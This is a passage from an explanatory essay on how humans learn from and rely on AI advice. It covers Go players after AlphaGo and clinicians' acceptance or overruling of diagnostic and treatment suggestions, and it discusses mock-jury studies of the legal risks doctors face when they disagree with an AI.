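There may be limits to how much can be taught this way. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers. If strong systems generally depend on processing that is unfamiliar to people, the ideas that pass a test of teachability may be the ones closest to what experts already know.

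### Go players after 2017

The chess puzzle study involved four people, but professional Go shows what happened across a whole profession. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and a strong program of the same kind became freely available the next year.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, using a superhuman program to rate each one. Players made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that had never been recorded in those situations, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

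Timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, since players could also have had better training or tougher competition. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army service might have held them back in other ways, but the comparison makes AI a much more likely explanation. The review also reports a study by Choi and colleagues in which move quality rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

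*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points out that since 2017 human players have increasingly chosen the same moves as the programs, and raises the possibility that they are copying them rather than coming up with ideas of their own. A copied move would count as new if no human had played it before, and as good because a similar program judges it. The programs certainly play well enough to judge moves. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. But the figures for novelty and quality don't show whether a player understands a new opening or has only memorised it.

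Copying the AI system's diagnosis would often be good enough for the patient, because a correct diagnosis helps whether or not the doctor could have worked it out. The doctor's understanding matters when the system is wrong or unavailable, or when the next patient is slightly different.

### Why games are easier to learn from

A Go player who doubts a program's move can play it out, try the obvious reply and see what goes wrong. The program will assess every position, and the player can repeat this as often as they like because a bad move harms nobody. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to test there than in science or medicine.

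A pathologist who learns to recognise a high-risk tumour gets no such answer. In one group of patients with stage II cancer, 57% of those whom Wulczyn and colleagues' model rated as high-risk survived the disease for five years, compared with 86% of those it rated as low-risk. Despite this large difference, most of the high-risk patients survived, so a pathologist who followed up only a few of them could easily and wrongly conclude that the warning was worthless. The opposite mistake is just as easy, as Vinas and colleagues showed in a study where physicians kept believing in meaningless AI labels after treating 60 imaginary patients.

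Some medical training can resemble a game by giving doctors feedback after each case. Groh and colleagues told doctors the right answer after each photograph but not how accurate the AI systems were, and the doctors seem to have used the answers to judge the system they were using. On photographs where the ordinary classifier and the improved one gave the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their lists of possible diagnoses 40% of the time with the ordinary one and 47% with the improved one. For primary care doctors, the figures were 54% and 61%. The analysis covered only the first ten photographs each doctor diagnosed.

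That shows doctors learning when to trust a system, which is different from learning dermatology. To test whether they also learn dermatology, researchers could use a long series of old cases with confirmed diagnoses, let the system suggest alternatives for the first few hundred, and then switch it off. If the doctors then thought of more correct alternatives than colleagues who had seen the same cases and answers without suggestions, the system would have taught them something. Such training would work best for diseases that a biopsy or scan can confirm, because it needs cases whose correct diagnosis is known.

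## Interviews, surveys and studies of legal risk: why clinicians accept or set aside a suggestion

Clinicians in the later Kenyan trial rarely followed red alerts in full, and the counts don't explain why. A clinician may have disagreed with an alert, had no time to read it or lacked the means to act on it. To learn the reasons, researchers have watched clinicians at work, asked them to think aloud and sent them questionnaires. Clinicians' own accounts call for some caution, because in the experiment with meaningless drug labels, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how closely they followed it.

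### Three marks on a CT scan

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina did ten months of fieldwork at a large American teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in the departments that read chest, breast and children's images. Each department had a neural network tool that gave results without explaining them. Newer tools are probably better than these three, but the study is about how the radiologists dealt with the tools they had.

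The chest radiologists first read a CT scan themselves, then clicked to see the tool's results. The tool circled anything it classified as a lung nodule. In most of the cases the researchers observed, its results differed from the radiologist's reading, most often because it marked spots that the radiologist hadn't.

One radiologist, Dr. T, finished reading a scan and then found three such marks. Puzzled, he examined each spot to work out what the tool had picked up. Chest radiologists did this by zooming in, changing the contrast, scrolling through the neighbouring slices and looking at older scans. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that ends abruptly may be a nodule. Lebovitz and colleagues present Dr. T as a radiologist who changed his opinion after checking.

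In the other two departments, radiologists mostly ignored the tool or accepted its results without much thought. The difference may come from the images, because radiologists can re-examine the many thin slices of a CT scan in several ways, while a mammogram or an ordinary X-ray gives them less to re-examine. Attitudes don't seem to explain it, since all three groups had similar views about AI and found the unexplained results frustrating. A comparison of three departments isn't conclusive, but it suggests that doctors question an AI's suggestion when they have a practical way to check it.

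The chest tool gave no explanation, but it gave a location. The word "embolism" on a list doesn't give a doctor a similar place to start unless it comes with a detail such as "swollen left calf". Dr. T also had an easier decision than the woman's doctor, because a nodule is usually only an additional finding.

These radiologists had little time for checking, and they did much less of it when the tool agreed with them. If neither had found a nodule, they moved on with relief. Dr. F said this "puts a big smile on my face". The two readings were independent, so their agreement was evidence, but a nodule that both had missed would not get a second look.

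### Following half of the advice

A clinician may accept only some parts of a recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this with 24 intensive care clinicians treating sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They used the records of 18,143 patients to rebuild the AI Clinician, an existing system that recommends a combination of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The study is therefore about treatment, not diagnosis. It also can't show whether clinicians relied on the system too much or too little, because nobody had shown that following it saves lives and the right treatment for a particular patient is often unknowable.

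Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients from hospital records. They saw the first without AI advice, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a written recommendation and a chart explaining how the system had classified the patient, and the fourth with five possible treatments ranked by score.

One patient, a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and poor kidney function, had already received fluids. The system recommended more fluids and more vasopressors. Her original clinicians gave more fluids but left the vasopressors unchanged, and most of the senior doctors who saw her case without AI chose the same.

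Another clinician who reads the advice and gives her only the fluids would be counted as following half of the recommendation, but might have done the same without it. For two of the other patients, most of the senior doctors who decided without AI (about four per patient) chose exactly what the system recommended. For the remaining patient, most differed from it on both fluids and vasopressors. The recordings of clinicians thinking aloud are therefore more useful than the agreement rates.

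Sivaraman and colleagues identified four patterns in those recordings. Some clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and some accepted at least part of it in every decision. Others accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. The fourth group negotiated, weighing each part separately and following some while adjusting or delaying others.

The clinicians rated the system 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the explanatory chart than with text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43), but the charts didn't seem to affect how often they followed its recommendations. They always saw the five ranked treatments last, so the effect of showing alternatives can't be separated from the effect of having already used the system twice.

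The woman with the clot needs a doctor who negotiates in this way and orders the scan while still considering pneumonia. But partial acceptance isn't always sensible. The sepsis system scored combinations of treatments, so its estimate for fluids with vasopressors doesn't apply to fluids alone.

### Senior and junior clinicians

Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied whether experience changes how clinicians use AI advice. They built AICare, a system that estimates risks for patients with advanced kidney disease and the risk of premature birth in pregnant women. It plots a patient's risk across visits and lists the factors that contribute most. Clinicians can open each factor to see the underlying measurements. A language model summarises the findings and makes a diagnostic recommendation.

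Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked with and without the system. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively, challenged the system's reasoning and took slightly longer. Juniors interacted with it less and used it mainly to organise their analysis. If the 16 were split evenly, each specialty had only four seniors and four juniors, so a few individuals could have produced the pattern. Lebovitz and colleagues studied a larger group and found that senior and junior radiologists used their tools in similar ways.

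Zhu and colleagues describe the juniors' behaviour as "cognitive scaffolding", meaning that the system gave them a structure for their own thinking. But the juniors may instead have read the summary and believed it. It is hard to tell from the study which happened, because diagnostic accuracy was about the same with AICare as without it. The clinicians found the work less demanding and felt more confident with AICare, but these effects are not clearly beneficial, since accuracy did not improve.

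The clinicians wanted the system to suggest specific follow-up tests and to link surprising findings to clinical guidelines. Either would give a doctor something to do with an unexpected diagnosis other than believe or dismiss it.

Guidelines would also help when a doctor doesn't know enough to judge a suggestion. In *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026) interviewed physicians about using chatbots in clinical decisions. Checking a suggestion against one's own knowledge, as the title describes, works well for a disease the doctor knows but had forgotten to consider, but badly for one the doctor has rarely seen, such as Lyme disease on dark skin.

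### Ratings, labels and reputations

Surveys can reach far more doctors than fieldwork, but they collect much less information from each one. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, Cofini, Muselli and colleagues (2026) asked Italian physicians to rate three diagnoses from ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, already an old model. The patient was a 32-year-old with ten days of fatigue and evening fever, swollen lymph nodes in the groin and a single genital ulcer. His history included Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and unprotected sex.

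The 529 physicians who completed this part rated their agreement with the correct diagnosis at 4.07 out of 5 on average, and with the two wrong ones at 2.57 and 1.82. Some of this gap surely reflects good judgement. But this part used a single case, so the correct diagnosis appeared in only one position on the list. If it came first, there is no way to tell from the survey how much of the gap came from doctors recognising the right answer and how much from a tendency to favour the top one.

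The physicians also didn't diagnose the patient before seeing ChatGPT's suggestions, so the 89% who agreed with the correct one may include many who would have thought of it anyway. They had few nonsensical suggestions to reject, because three experienced clinicians had screened the list. Participants recruited their colleagues, and 59% of the sample worked in central Italy, so the figures may not represent Italian doctors.

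The ratings also don't show what the doctors would do next. A doctor who gave a score of 2 might ignore the diagnosis, or might consider it unlikely but still want to rule it out.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This is evidence that doctors, at least in this group, don't generally reject a suggestion simply because it comes from a machine. It doesn't show that they relied on the advice appropriately, because they could have accepted the same mistakes from both sources.

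Accepting advice in a study is also different from telling colleagues where it came from. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* describes a survey experiment with three versions, conducted in August 2024 at two Johns Hopkins hospitals in Baltimore. Medical Economics' *Physicians who use AI face a 'competence penalty,' Johns Hopkins study finds* (2025) reports that clinicians regarded a doctor who relied on AI for decisions as less skilled and less competent than one who didn't use it. The penalty was smaller but still present when the doctor used AI to verify a decision.

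The two results are compatible, because a doctor may find an AI's alternative diagnosis convincing and still hesitate to tell a senior colleague that it came from a chatbot. That hesitation could keep the woman with the clot from getting her scan, since a junior doctor may need the senior's support to get it. But neither study tested whether embarrassment stops doctors from acting.

### Overruling an AI in front of a jury

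Dr. E, a radiologist in the American fieldwork, gave this reason for checking the tool's work: "at the end of the day, you're still responsible." Research with mock juries suggests that overruling an AI system may increase that responsibility.

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports on simulated malpractice cases that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues describe in *NEJM AI*. Participants acted as jurors, and the researchers varied whether the AI had agreed with the radiologist. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

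When the AI had flagged the condition that the radiologist missed, participants sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Axios doesn't give those rates, so its report doesn't show the size of the difference. The percentages are chances of losing once a case has reached a jury, and they don't measure how likely a doctor who overrules an AI is to face a jury.

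In both cases the AI was right. Such disagreements are the most likely to end in a lawsuit, because a patient whose doctor correctly dismissed a false alarm has nothing to sue about. Most alerts in the German breast screening study didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis, so a jury considering a missed cancer there would be looking at an unusual alert. Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, perhaps because knowing how often the system raises false alarms helped them see why a careful doctor might have dismissed this one.

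Clinicians still face legal risk when they follow the AI. Zhu and colleagues cite an argument that clinicians become "liability sinks" when they must answer for errors in a system they can't examine. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who make a similar point and found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI or the hospitals that adopt it.

In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such a law would help a doctor misled by a wrong suggestion, but it might not help one who overruled a correct suggestion. If it protected only the first, doctors would have another reason to go along with the AI. The mock verdicts are only a rough guide to what courts will do, because there are few legal precedents so far and real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate at length.

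### When the AI lists several diagnoses

The cases Bettelheim describes involve an AI that flags one condition. None involves a list of possible diagnoses, so what follows is inference.

Suppose the woman's doctor treats her for pneumonia, orders no scan, and she dies of the embolism that the system listed second. It isn't clear whether the AI agreed with the doctor. The defence could say that it did, because it ranked pneumonia first. The family could reply that the word "embolism" was on the screen and the doctor did nothing about it. The mock-jury results suggest that the family's argument would persuade jurors to some extent, but the defence's argument might reduce its effect.

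A list also makes disagreement unavoidable, because a doctor who pursues one of five competing diagnoses has to set aside the other four. This happens with every patient, and the doctor is usually right to do it. If one of the four later proves correct, the record will contain what looks like a warning. Jurors would probably blame the doctor less for this than for ignoring a single alert, especially if they saw the whole list with its probabilities, but only an experiment could confirm this.

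The doctor could avoid the problem by testing for everything on the list. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine even with single alerts. A patient for whom the system lists embolism with a probability of 1% is below the testing threshold calculated earlier. Using the same worst-case figures, scanning 1,000 such patients would find nine of the ten clots, and treating those nine would save one or two lives. But the scans would also give about 50 false alarms, and treating those patients with blood thinners would cause two or three serious bleeds. A jury hearing a case about a clot nobody looked for would probably never hear about the 990 patients who were better off without the scan.

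A list of suggested diagnoses might not lead doctors to order more scans. In the Swiss emergency departments, doctors who read Isabel's suggestions ordered no more scans than usual. But fear of lawsuits may be weaker in Switzerland than in the United States.

A simpler protection might be a short note explaining why the doctor didn't pursue a dangerous alternative. Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could improve jurors' view of whether a doctor had met the duty of care. A written reason for rejecting a suggested diagnosis may have a similar effect, though this is a guess. The note could also help the patient. A doctor who had to write why embolism was unlikely would have a reason to look at the woman's legs, and would then find it hard to justify dismissing embolism.
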